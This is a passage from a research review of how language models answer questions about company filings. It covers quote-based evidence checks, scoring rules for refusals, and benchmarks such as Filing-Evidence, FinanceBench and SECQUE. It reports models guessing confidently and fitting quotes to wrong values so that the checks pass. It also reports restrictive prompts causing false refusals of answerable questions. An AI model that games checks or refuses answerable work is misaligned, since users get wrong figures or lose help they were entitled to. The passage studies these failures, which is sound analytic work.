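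Models seem to use memory more often to work with familiar material than to recall the answer itself. If the same holds for filings, most wrong answers after the NVIDIA edit will match neither the original figure nor the edited one, and a tester who looks only for 128.3 will miss most of the effect. Unfamiliar text alone doesn't seem to explain the drop, because six of the nine models showed no significant decline on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same. But the size of the drop is somewhat uncertain, because mistakes in the new answer keys could have contributed to it, even though 15 people checked the templates.

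More reasoning didn't remove the effect. Across all question types, GPT-OSS-20B scored 3.1 points lower on the invented versions at low reasoning effort and about 4.4 points lower at medium and high effort, although the difference between those gaps wasn't significant.

### Judgments that ignore the filing

Some questions about a filing require a judgment, such as how serious a risk is. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) removed self-contained passages from 20 complete 10-Ks and measured whether a model's investment judgment changed. A passage affected the judgment when it appeared in a short excerpt but had essentially no influence in the complete filing, even though the model stated the passage's facts correctly in all 20 cases when asked directly.

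They also ran a more controlled version with 12 companies, in which they inserted a risk disclosure, such as a limit in a loan agreement, and varied the amount of unrelated text around it. In a 2,000-token filing, the disclosure raised their main model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. Somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the effect became indistinguishable from that of inserting neutral text. With more capable models, the effect remained detectable in longer filings.

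Extended reasoning didn't restore the effect, and repeating the disclosure word for word near the question did little. A short, structured restatement of the relevant facts just before the question worked better, with an effect of 8.5 points at 128,000 tokens. This complicates Anthropic's advice to have the model copy out passages word for word before it answers. Copying may be enough when the model has to find a figure, but it may need the facts in a more usable form to make a judgment. A context-only instruction wouldn't expose the problem, because the model can ignore the filing without adding anything from outside it.

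### Asking for a page number and an exact quote

Since users can't edit every filing before asking about it, they can instead ask the model for the page number and the exact line that contains the figure, and have software compare the quote with the page. This catches a recalled figure that the page doesn't show, but an answer still passes if the model settled on the number first and then found a line that contains it.

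In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested this approach with Filing-Evidence, a benchmark of 1,000 questions about 90 filings. The filings are the latest 10-K and 10-Q from each of 45 large US companies as of mid-November 2026. The answer keys come from inline XBRL tags, the machine-readable labels in a filing that record each figure's value, unit, scale and period.

Each question names a company, an item and a period, and comes with three pages in random order: the page with the answer, an adjacent page and a random one. For 125 questions the figure isn't on any of the pages, and the right response is "not found". Otherwise the model must return a value, its scale, a page number and a quoted line. The checker then works in four steps:

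1. It confirms that the response has the required format.
2. It confirms that the cited page is one of the three in the prompt.
3. It looks for the quote on that page, requiring an exact match apart from spacing.
4. It looks for the value inside the quote.

The checker works without the answer key, as a real user would, and answers are scored against the key afterwards. An answer is confident-wrong if it passes all four steps but gives a wrong value for an answerable question.

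NVIDIA's interest expense of 257 could pass the Filing-Evidence check, but its coverage ratio of 128.3 couldn't, because that number doesn't appear in the filing. Filing-Evidence therefore tests only whether models can look up figures. Du and Tang's scoring rule extends the idea to ratios by requiring evidence for both the numerator and the denominator.

Nandula tested ten open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. In the plain setup, each model answered once without using its reasoning mode, except gpt-oss-20b, which can't turn reasoning off and used low effort. A second setup allowed one retry after a failed check, and a third used the reasoning mode of the models that have one. Accuracy is the percentage of the 875 answerable questions that the model answered correctly with evidence that passed. The columns marked "CW" count confident-wrong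 answers out of all 1,000:

| | Plain accuracy | Plain CW | Retry accuracy | Retry CW | Reasoning accuracy | Reasoning CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7 | 36 | 84.5 | 36 | 74.6 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4 | 112 | 77.4 | 118 | 80.7 | 56 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 73.3 | 64 | 76.2 | 72 | 81.3 | 38 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 70.9 | 110 | 73.0 | 111 | 82.3 | 61 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 66.7 | 77 | 69.6 | 86 | – | – |
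| Gemma-3-12B | 61.4 | 117 | 64.3 | 134 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 | 102 | 62.7 | 124 | – | – |
| Phi-4 | 57.3 | 151 | 60.8 | 167 | – | – |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 42.3 | 105 | 42.4 | 105 | 54.4 | 72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 17.1 | 70 | 17.3 | 70 | – | – |

Plain accuracy varied widely by model, from 17.1% to 82.7%. It also varied by type of content. Across the ten models, accuracy was 79.2% for current-period figures in the main statements, 46.0% for business segments and 41.4% for numbers in prose.

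### Wrong answers with genuine quotes

The ten models gave 944 confident-wrong answers in the plain setup. In 57% of them the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong, as when a model reports 257 million as 257 thousand. Another 30% took a figure for the wrong period or from the wrong column of the right line. The remaining 13% gave the wrong item.

One question was about Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months ended September 30, 2025. Qwen3.5-9B quoted the right line, "Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145", but answered −2,874 million. The correct figure was 3,145 million, one column to the right. The answer passed every check because the page was valid and the quote was exact and contained the number. The quote left out the column headings, which would have revealed the mistake. Nandula suggests also requiring models to quote the column heading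 and the statement of units, and checking that they belong to the chosen figure.

Retrying can't reduce the number of confident-wrong answers, because they have already passed every check and only answers that fail a check are retried. On a retry, the model is told which check failed but not the correct answer. Retrying raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points, but it can also add confident-wrong answers when the model responds to a failed check by finding a line that contains its wrong value.

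Phi-4 retried 177 answers, of which 31 became correct and 16 became confident-wrong. Across all ten models, retrying added 204 correct answers and 79 confident-wrong ones. This could be worse than not retrying if a person would otherwise have reviewed the rejected answers, because the 79 wrong ones no longer appear to need review.

### What reasoning changed

Using the reasoning mode reduced confident-wrong answers for all five models that offer it, significantly for four of them. For gpt-oss-20b, going from low to high effort cut them from 112 to 56. Accuracy rose for four of the five models. One likely reason is that working through the column headings and units before answering makes mismatches easier to catch, though Nandula didn't test this. Reasoning also introduced new errors. Granite-4.2-8B avoided 51 of its earlier confident-wrong answers but gave 25 new ones on other questions.

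Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 74.6% because it often reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. This happened on 180 questions, and on 88 of those it produced no readable answer. On the 699 answerable questions that it finished within the limit, it scored 85.1%, compared with 84.4% for the plain setup on the same questions. A higher limit might have prevented much of the fall, but the unfinished questions may also have been harder. Reasoning increased the average number of generated tokens for every model, by a factor of between 8 and 67.

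### When the figure is not on the pages

In the plain setup, the rate of correct "not found" answers ranged from 77.6% for Gemma-3-12B to 100% for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. Nemotron's perfect score is not very informative by itself, because the model answered only 42.3% of the answerable questions correctly.

Across the ten models, 82 of 1,250 responses to these questions were something other than "not found", and 73 of the 82 passed every check. The numbers in those 73 must have been on the page to pass, although Nandula describes the answers as invented. The models had taken a real figure for something else and presented it as the one the question asked for. The 944 confident-wrong answers don't include these 73, because that count covers only answerable questions.

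### How far the Filing-Evidence results can be trusted

Nandula worked alone and relied on an AI assistant for quality control. The assistant reviewed samples of 100 questions, and Nandula revised the question builder after each of the first three rounds. The fourth sample scored 98 out of 100, just meeting the preset threshold. Nandula didn't independently verify the full sample or carry out a planned manual review of the error categories, so the 57/30/13 split depends on automatic rules. For 30 questions, the page with the answer doesn't state its units. Excluding those questions lowers the share of scale or unit errors only from 57% to 54%, so the missing units explain little of the problem. Each model ran only once per setup, with a single prompt.

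The models' size is a bigger limitation, since much larger models probably misread fewer units and columns, though they still make unit errors. In *FAITH* (2025), a test on filings from 453 S&P 500 companies, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97.8% of values right but only 93.1% of units. A language model labeled that data, so some of the apparent unit errors may be labeling mistakes. On a smaller set labeled by people, Gemini got 97.7% of units and 95.7% of values right.

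## What permission to refuse changes and how refusals are scored

When a model is permitted to refuse, its response can be a right answer, a wrong answer or a refusal. Whether it should refuse depends on how likely its answer is to be right and how much damage a wrong figure would do. A simple scoring rule expresses both on the same scale.

### When an answer is worth giving

Score a right answer as 1 point, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −L, so that L is the cost of an error relative to the benefit of a right answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

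p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L

A refusal always scores 0, so answering pays when p(1 + L) is greater than L, which means

p > L / (1 + L)

Suppose a right coverage ratio saves an analyst 15 minutes, while a wrong one takes an hour to find and correct. Then L, the ratio of the loss to the gain, is 4 and the threshold is 4/5, so the model should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. With L = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with L = 9 it is 90%. With L = 0, any chance of being right is enough to justify answering.

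The rule sets no penalty for a refusal, even when the user needed an answer. If a refusal is penalized R points, the threshold falls to (L − R) / (1 + L). At L = 4, a half-point penalty for refusing lowers the threshold from 80% to 70%.

Under a context-only instruction, p is the probability that the answer is both right and supported by the page. A model may be 95% sure of a figure from memory, but p is still close to zero if the page doesn't support it.

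Permission to refuse also does little to prevent mistakes made with high confidence, such as the scale errors in Nandula's Filing-Evidence test. A model that misreads thousands as millions may still have near-total confidence in its answer, and will then answer instead of refusing at any reasonable L.

The rule does help with the retries in that test, which added 204 right answers and 79 confident-wrong ones. If a rejected answer counts as a refusal, retrying raises the score only when L is below about 2.6 (204/79).

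### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Plain accuracy gives points only for right answers, which amounts to setting L to 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that refusing is never the best choice under this grading. A refusal always scores zero, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right and therefore an expected score above zero. Retrieval doesn't change this, because guessing still has a higher expected score than refusing whenever the search fails to find the answer.

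Developers tune and select models by their benchmark scores, so Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy-based benchmarks lead models to keep guessing confidently even when other parts of training discourage it. They found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give that response less credit than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

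OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, shows that accuracy can hide a high error rate. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and refused 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and refused 1%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but at L = 1 it scores −51 points per 100 questions, against −4 for the newer one.

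Permission to refuse doesn't reliably stop a model from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The 2025 paper proposes putting the scoring rule in the prompt. For a 75% threshold, the prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. The paper lists this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3. A filing prompt that only adds "if the pages do not let you answer, say so" does not specify the penalty for an error.

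### What happens when the prompt states the stakes

The argument later appeared in *Nature* with an experiment. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran four leading models of 2025 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They tried stating the scoring rule in the prompt, and they also tried a consistency check, in which a model answered twice and refused if it judged its two answers inconsistent. These are the scores at L = 1, in points per 100 questions:

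| | Neither | Scoring stated | Consistency check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Both measures helped every model, and using them together helped most. But when the prompt didn't state the scoring, the consistency check lowered plain accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who chooses methods by plain accuracy would have rejected it.

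Kalai and colleagues also report that with the scoring stated, the check improved accuracy even at L = 0. That comparison is less convincing than it looks, because at L = 0 the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of refusing.

Telling a cautious model how it will be scored can also make it guess. GPT-5-mini refused 63.2% of the questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, but only 1.5% when told that errors carried no penalty. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction.

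The models still answered too often when errors carried a large penalty. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, even though the prompt stated the penalty, so they would have done better by refusing every question. SimpleQA supplies no document, so these results don't give an error rate for filings, but they do show that a model can still answer too often when it is told the penalty for errors.

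*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes several experiments in which models refused more as the stakes rose but didn't follow the stated threshold. In one, GPT-4o refused 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Kim and Jung found that an instruction to abstain changed refusals more than the size of the penalty did, and Zong and colleagues found that an explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama-3-8B answer far fewer questions. Developers who add permission to refuse should therefore test the exact wording on the model they plan to use.

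Separating the decision whether to answer from the answer itself may help. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes another experiment, in which models made better choices when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score in separate steps. For a filing question, the model could calculate the ratio, estimate the chance that it had used the right lines and columns, and only then decide whether to give the figure. The estimate is the weak point because models tend to overstate their confidence.

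### Objections to OpenAI's argument

ScienceAlert published a reply arguing that the proposed fix would spoil the user experience if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. *Fake It Till It Makes It* (Simanaitis, 2025) recounts a similar worry from Celina Zhao in *Science*, who suggested that such answers could break AI's business model. In terms of the scoring rule, the objection is that R is high and L is low for casual users. It is weaker for an analyst, who can look up a missing interest expense in a few minutes but may not notice a wrong one.

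A more serious objection is that the argument doesn't establish how much of the problem is due to grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but don't separate them empirically. Similarly, the SimpleQA comparison shows that accuracy scores hide o4-mini's errors, but not that accuracy-based grading made the model guess.

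*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) suggests that training on human ratings may also cause hallucinations, because raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. It also cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on all possible inputs. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. Both positions can be true if a model must leave some answerable questions unanswered to avoid every error.

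The proof that accuracy rewards guessing doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, because a benchmark with L = 0 doesn't penalize guessing, whatever its cause.

### Rescoring FinanceBench

FinanceBench shows how much the choice of L matters for filings. Islam and colleagues assembled 10,231 questions about 40 companies and tested models on a sample of 150. Fifty were standard questions that suit most companies, such as whether the company paid a dividend. Annotators with a finance background wrote fifty more for particular companies, and the last fifty came from templates and ask for metrics such as operating income. The team spot-checked samples of every model's hand-labelled responses.

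The tests ran in November 2023. In the table, "shared store" means that the software searched passages from all 360 filings, and "single store" means that it searched only the relevant filing. The last two columns apply the scoring rule to the published counts:

| | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, no filing | 14 | 5 | 126 | 9 | −6 |
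| Llama 2, shared store | 29 | 104 | 17 | −75 | −387 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, shared store | 29 | 20 | 101 | 9 | −51 |
| Llama 2, single store | 62 | 81 | 7 | −19 | −262 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, single store | 75 | 17 | 58 | 58 | 7 |
| Claude 2, whole filing | 114 | 32 | 4 | 82 | −14 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, whole filing | 118 | 26 | 6 | 92 | 14 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, evidence pages | 128 | 22 | 0 | 106 | 40 |

The top row adds up to only 145. Its refusal count should probably be 131, which would bring the row to 150 and match the paper's total of 324 refusals across all eight setups.

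With the shared store, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 both have 19% accuracy. The paper's abstract reports that GPT-4-Turbo with retrieval "incorrectly answered or refused to answer 81%" of questions, and the same is true of Llama 2. But GPT-4-Turbo gave 20 wrong answers and Llama 2 gave 104, so their scores are 84 points apart at L = 1.

Comparing GPT-4-Turbo's results with the whole filing and with the single store is harder, because the whole filing produced more right answers and also more wrong ones. The scores are equal when

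118 − 26L = 75 − 17L

which gives 43 = 9L, or L ≈ 4.8. Below that the whole filing wins, and above it the more cautious retrieval setup does.

The crossover at L = 4.8 has no practical importance, though, because both setups score about −6 there and using neither would be better. The retrieval setup drops below zero at L = 4.4 and the whole filing at L = 4.5, so the whole filing is the better choice wherever either is worth using. The crossover is also sensitive to small changes in the results, and would fall to 3.7 if two of the correct whole-filing answers had been wrong.

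These refusals reveal little about the effect of giving permission, because the prompts may or may not have included permission to refuse. Islam and colleagues used the default system prompts, which are the standing instructions that come before a user's question. They write that an appendix describes the prompt templates, but it shows only variations in the wording of the questions. The front page of their repository lists the questions, the filings and the labelled responses, but no templates. The results do suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal, since GPT-4-Turbo refused 101 times and Llama 2 only 17 times with the same kind of store.

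The position of the question in the prompt also affected accuracy. With the whole filing in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 79% to 25% when the question came before the filing instead of after it, and Claude 2's fell from 76% to 37%. Islam and colleagues suspect that the models failed to retain the question over thousands of tokens. With only the evidence pages, GPT-4-Turbo was slightly more accurate with the question first, at 89% against 85%.

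### Coverage, accuracy among answered questions and false refusals

Two ratios explain why the whole filing did better. Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers, rightly or wrongly. Accuracy among answered questions is the share of those answers that are right:

coverage = (right + wrong) / all questions

accuracy among answered = right / (right + wrong)

| | Coverage | Accuracy among answered |
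|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, shared store | 89% | 22% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, shared store | 33% | 59% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, single store | 61% | 82% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, whole filing | 96% | 82% |

GPT-4-Turbo answered far more questions with the whole filing than with the single store, and its answers were about equally reliable. Its 58 refusals with the single store therefore made its answers there almost no more reliable.

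A fair report needs both numbers. Coverage alone would favor Llama 2 over GPT-4-Turbo on the shared store, and accuracy among answered questions alone would favor a model that answers one easy question and refuses the other 149. Together they let readers calculate the average score per question for their own L. With c for coverage and a for accuracy among answered questions, it is

c × [a(1 + L) − L]

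The part in square brackets is positive only when a is greater than L / (1 + L). This is the same threshold as for a single answer, so a user can also use it to check whether a whole setup is better than refusing everything. At L = 4, more than 80% of the answers a setup gives must be correct, and Claude 2 narrowly missed this with 78%.

Any combined score, such as FailSafeQA's, depends on a choice about how to weigh errors against refusals. SECQUE has three grades, none of them for refusals, so it doesn't measure coverage.

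Neither ratio shows whether a particular refusal was justified. To count false refusals, a tester has to know whether the context contained the answer. None of GPT-4-Turbo's refusals were false when it had no filing, and it refused nothing when it had the evidence pages. Its six refusals with the whole filing were probably false, unless the answer was in a part that the researchers cut to fit the model's limit. The 101 refusals with the shared store could be justified or false, because the published counts don't show how often the search missed the relevant passage.

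When a test includes unanswerable questions, the tester should report coverage separately for answerable and unanswerable ones. The ideal coverage is 100% on answerable questions, where every refusal is false, and zero on unanswerable ones. Pooling the two results would hide false refusals among justified ones.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, also want benchmarks to report calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its actual success rate. Calibration would help explain why a model refuses too much or too little, but it can't replace the other two numbers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can answer every question wrongly and still be perfectly calibrated if it gives its confidence as 0% each time.

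## An experiment that crossed stepwise reasoning with a context-only prompt that permits refusal

SECQUE has no grade for refusals, but one of its prompts permits them. Ben Yoash and colleagues gave seven models a plain prompt and a restrictive one, which confines the model to the supplied text and lets it decline to answer. They ran both prompts with and without a request for stepwise reasoning. The restrictive prompt lowered accuracy by about ten points without that request and by about three points with it. The cause is unclear because the experiment wasn't designed to identify it.

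### The questions and the judge

Three financial analysts wrote the 565 questions, and two other experts reviewed them. The questions draw on 45 filings by 29 companies, dated from July 2018 to August 2024. Of these questions, 220 ask for comparisons or trends, 188 concern ratios, 85 concern risk factors, and 72 ask for an analyst's conclusion, such as what Discover's debt-to-equity ratio suggests about its stability. The writers had to make sure that each question could be answered from the supplied pages alone, so any refusal is an error.

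The supplied pages average about 5,400 tokens, but the longest set runs to 32,600. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, could take only 16,000, so it could not answer the questions with the longest page sets under any prompt. Jiang and colleagues also criticize the comparison questions for covering only financial metrics within a single reporting period. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well a model follows, for example, a company's risk factors over three years.

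GPT-4o compares each answer with the reference five times, each time giving 0 for incorrect, 1 for partially correct or 2 for correct. A total of 6 or more counts as correct, 4 or 5 as partially correct, and anything lower as incorrect. In the researchers' check, the five scores never differed by more than a point, so one 2 among four 1s is enough to make an answer correct. One 0 among four 1s still leaves it partially correct, with a total of 4, although the paper describes a single 0 as being as decisive as a single 2.

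To check the judge, financial experts graded 124 answers by GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. The experts agreed with 90.5% of the judge's "correct" grades, and the judge graded as correct 80% of the answers that the experts accepted. Across all three grades, the judge and the experts matched 75% of the time. The researchers picked questions on which several automated judges disagreed, which lowers these figures compared with ordinary questions, but they also chose the two thresholds to fit the same 124 answers, which raises the figures. GPT-4o doesn't seem to have favored its own answers much as the judge, since the experts agreed with 89.5% of its "correct" grades for GPT-4o's answers and 91.5% for Llama's.

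### The four prompts, clause by clause

The plain prompt, which the paper calls the baseline, tells the model to "answer the question based on the document". So even the baseline points to the document, and the comparison is between a mild context instruction and a strict one. The restrictive prompt, which the paper calls "financial", says "based only on the provided context" and then forbids any additional context. It adds several more clauses at once:

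| | Baseline | Restrictive | Baseline with steps | Restrictive with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the document | yes | only | yes | only |
| Be concise and accurate | – | yes | – | yes |
| If unable to answer, say so | – | yes | – | yes |
| Do not guess or suggest own solutions | – | yes | – | yes |
| Think step by step before answering | – | – | yes | yes |
| Must provide the correct answer | – | – | yes | yes |
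| Begin with detailed reasoning | – | – | yes | yes |

The ban on suggesting "your own solutions" is poorly suited to analysts' questions. A ratio question usually requires the model to supply a formula that the filing doesn't print, and a question about financial stability asks for a judgment. Those two types make up 260 of the 565 questions. A model that takes this ban and the one on additional context literally could decline many of them even when the document contains every figure it needs.

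The instruction "You must provide the correct answer" also conflicts with the permission to refuse. It appears only in the prompt versions with steps, so part of the apparent effect of reasoning may come from the order to answer.

### The results

Strict accuracy is the percentage of answers that the judge graded fully correct:

| | Baseline | Restrictive | Baseline with steps | Restrictive with steps |
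|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69 | 62 | 67 | 63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64 | 38 | 60 | 56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65 | 60 | 63 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61 | 49 | 60 | 55 |
| Phi-4 | 56 | 55 | 57 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 41 | 44 | 40 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 46 | 32 | 45 | 44 |
| Unweighted mean | 58.4 | 48.1 | 56.6 | 53.4 |
| Mean output tokens | 283 | 152 | 437 | 335 |

On average, the restrictive clauses lowered accuracy by 10.3 points when the prompt did not ask for stepwise reasoning and by 3.1 points when it did. Asking for steps lowered accuracy by 1.9 points under the baseline prompt and raised it by 5.3 points under the restrictive one. Ben Yoash and colleagues call these findings surprising because they expected both clearer instructions and stepwise reasoning to help.

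Two models account for much of the average effect. GPT-4o-mini lost 26 points under the restrictive prompt and regained 18 of them with stepwise reasoning. Mistral-Nemo lost 14 and regained 12. Without these two models, the restrictive clauses lowered the average score by 6.4 points without stepwise reasoning and 3.4 points with it, so the difference shrinks from 7.1 points to 3.0.

Some of what remains could be noise. With 565 questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2 points. The researchers also tried the baseline prompt with the question before the document instead of after it, which gives a rough gauge of how much scores vary with a minor prompt change. Mean accuracy hardly changed, but the changes for individual models ranged from a 3-point drop to a 4-point gain. Stepwise reasoning changed the accuracy lost to the restrictive clauses by 0 to 3 points for GPT-4o,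 Phi-4 and the two Llamas, which is too little to support a conclusion. The change was larger for Qwen2.5, at 7 points, and GPT-4o-mini, at 22.

(The researchers credit newer models for the small effect of question order, which had been huge in FinanceBench. Shorter contexts would explain it as well, since order mattered little in FinanceBench too when the prompt held only the evidence pages.)

The safest reading is that the restrictive prompt lowered most models' scores, a few of them by a lot, and that stepwise reasoning removed most of the large losses. With stepwise reasoning, the restrictive clauses lowered no model's score by more than 5 points.

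### Did the models refuse?

GPT-4o-mini's score under the restrictive prompt most needs explaining, because it fell below that of Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model on every other prompt. GPT-4o-mini can't have lost the ability to read an income statement, so the prompt must have changed how it used the information.

Refusal is the obvious suspect, and although the paper doesn't count refusals, its figures do allow a rough check. Besides strict accuracy it reports a normalized score, which gives half credit for partially correct answers. Twice the difference between the two scores is therefore the share of partially correct answers, and whatever is left is the share graded incorrect. Averaged over the seven models, that gives these percentages:

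| | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.4 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Restrictive | 48.1 | 20.0 | 31.9 |
| Baseline with steps | 56.6 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Restrictive with steps | 53.4 | 22.0 | 24.6 |

Nearly all of the drop in correct answers showed up as a rise in "incorrect" ones. For GPT-4o-mini, the context-only prompt raised the incorrect share from 18% to 44%, and adding stepwise reasoning lowered it to 26%. The prompt could have turned right answers into refusals, since a judge comparing "I can't answer the question" with a reference answer would presumably give it 0. But the incorrect share would also rise if the prompt turned right answers into wrong numbers.

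### Did the answers lose their working?

The restrictive prompt cut the average response from 283 tokens to 152. Refusals are short, but they can explain only part of the drop. If a refusal takes about 20 tokens, the other responses would have averaged only about 214 tokens even if every response graded incorrect under the restrictive prompt was a refusal. Models must also have shortened their answers, presumably because the prompt included an instruction to be concise.

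That could hurt because models in the baseline condition were already working things out. A response of 283 tokens has room for a formula and two divisions, which is probably why asking for steps added nothing there. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) reports the opposite result on FinQA, where stepwise answers beat direct ones by 6.6 to 7.6 points, depending on the search method. The two results are consistent if "direct" on FinQA meant giving the number with little or no working, since SECQUE's baseline never discouraged working. On this reading, the request for steps restored the working that the conciseness clause had removed.

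Length doesn't fully explain the lower scores, though. Responses to the restrictive prompt with steps were longer than baseline responses (335 tokens against 283) but still scored 5 points lower. Outside finance, conciseness alone seems to lower correctness only slightly. In *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025), telling models to write as concisely as possible lowered it by an average of 1.7 points. But many general questions need no calculation, so a shorter answer leaves out less that matters.

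### Did the judge prefer longer answers?

Some of SECQUE's reference answers contain more than the question requires. One question asks for a comparison of the deposits of Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon on June 30, 2024. A concise answer would be $433,105 million against $304,311 million. The reference also gives each bank's balance six months earlier and the growth since then, 1.1% and 7.3%. A judge that checks an answer against this reference may mark the concise one down for omitting these extra figures.

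If that had happened often, the share of partially correct answers should have risen under the restrictive prompt, but it stayed at about 20%. This counts against judge preference as the main cause but doesn't rule it out, because some answers could have dropped from correct to partially correct while a similar number dropped from partially correct to incorrect. The experts' check of the judge doesn't settle the question either, since the paper doesn't break the agreement down by prompt or answer length.

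From the published figures, I can only guess how to rank the other two causes, because lost working and refusals would produce almost the same numbers.

### Why the design cannot settle it

The restrictive prompt changes four things at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of permitting refusal or of asking for conciseness. The results by question type cover only the baseline prompt, so they cannot show whether the restrictive prompt hurt performance most on ratio questions.

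The missing refusal counts matter even more, because without them it is unclear whether the restrictive prompt did any harm. The published scores are compatible with two cases. In the first, every response graded incorrect under the restrictive prompt was a refusal and none of the baseline's were. The restrictive prompt would then have 48.1% right and nothing wrong, against 58.4% right and 21.3% wrong for the baseline, with partially correct answers about equal. Under the scoring rule for refusals, it would come out ahead if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about half the credit for a right one. In the second case, none of those responses were refusals, and the restrictive prompt would score lower than the baseline whatever the penalty.

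Every SECQUE question can be answered from the supplied pages, so a refusal can only lower strict accuracy, and the metric would not reward a prompt for stopping a model from inventing figures. The 10.3-point drop fairly measures how much the restrictive prompt reduced accuracy on questions with good evidence, but it doesn't show whether an analyst should use the prompt.

### Later tests that vary fewer clauses

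The SECQUE models all date from 2024, and there seems to be no replication of the four prompts on newer models. The dataset page by Ben Yoash and colleagues lists only the original seven models. *FinSAgent* (2026) uses 100 of the SECQUE questions to compare question-answering systems instead of prompts. It instructs its simplest system to answer only from the retrieved text and to abstain if the evidence is insufficient. If the SECQUE result carries over, such an instruction could put a system at a disadvantage against those with looser prompts.

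The closest thing to a clause-by-clause test comes from *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026). It uses 1,091 questions about long documents of many kinds, 117 of them about financial reports. The main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, received the evidence pages as text and images for answerable questions, and the three best keyword matches for unanswerable ones. One instruction told it to use only the document and be concise, and the others added permission to refuse, stepwise reasoning or both. These are percentages:

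| | Accuracy, all answerable | Accuracy, table questions | False refusals | Unanswerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 52.5 | 48.4 | 6.2 | 45.5 |
| Context-only and concise | 45.7 | 40.1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| The same, with permission to refuse | 41.4 | 39.2 | 27.7 | 74.6 |
| The same, with steps | 53.1 | 55.3 | 6.6 | 43.0 |
| The same, with both | 53.0 | 57.1 | 19.9 | 85.5 |

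The instruction to use only the context and be concise lowered the score by 6.8 points, while false refusals stayed flat. Wrong values and wrong counts increased. A restrictive prompt can therefore do much of its harm without causing more refusals, which makes the loss of written-out reasoning a more serious possible explanation for the SECQUE result than it first appears. Because the instruction combined two requirements, the experiment can't show whether "only" or "concise" caused the drop.

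Permission to refuse lowered accuracy by another 4.3 points, which was small compared with the 21.7-point rise in false refusals. On balance, about four in five of the additional false refusals replaced answers that would have been wrong. With stepwise reasoning, permission to refuse barely reduced accuracy.

On table questions, which are the closest to filings, the full combination scored almost 9 points higher than no instruction. This is more encouraging than the SECQUE result, where the restrictive prompt with steps stayed below the plain baseline on average. Adding steps to permission to refuse recovered accuracy, but the exact amount is uncertain because the gain is 11.6 points based on the accuracies above and 9.2 in the paper's significance test.

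How much stepwise reasoning recovers also depends on the model, as it did in SECQUE. Google's Gemma-3-12B lost 10.7 points when the prompt confined it to the document and let it refuse, and stepwise reasoning recovered only 1.1 points, a gain indistinguishable from zero. For Qwen3-VL-8B, also telling the model not to decline questions that the evidence supports reduced false refusals only from 27.7% to 23.2%.

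Some studies have tested single instructions on filings, but they tested other instructions. In *FINSKILLOPS*, Ma, Tai and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates short rules from its past mistakes, then removed the rules one at a time. On their 114 in-house questions, graded from 0 to 5, the full system scored 4.55, compared with 4.21 without the rule for matching reporting periods and 4.34 without the rule for checking units.

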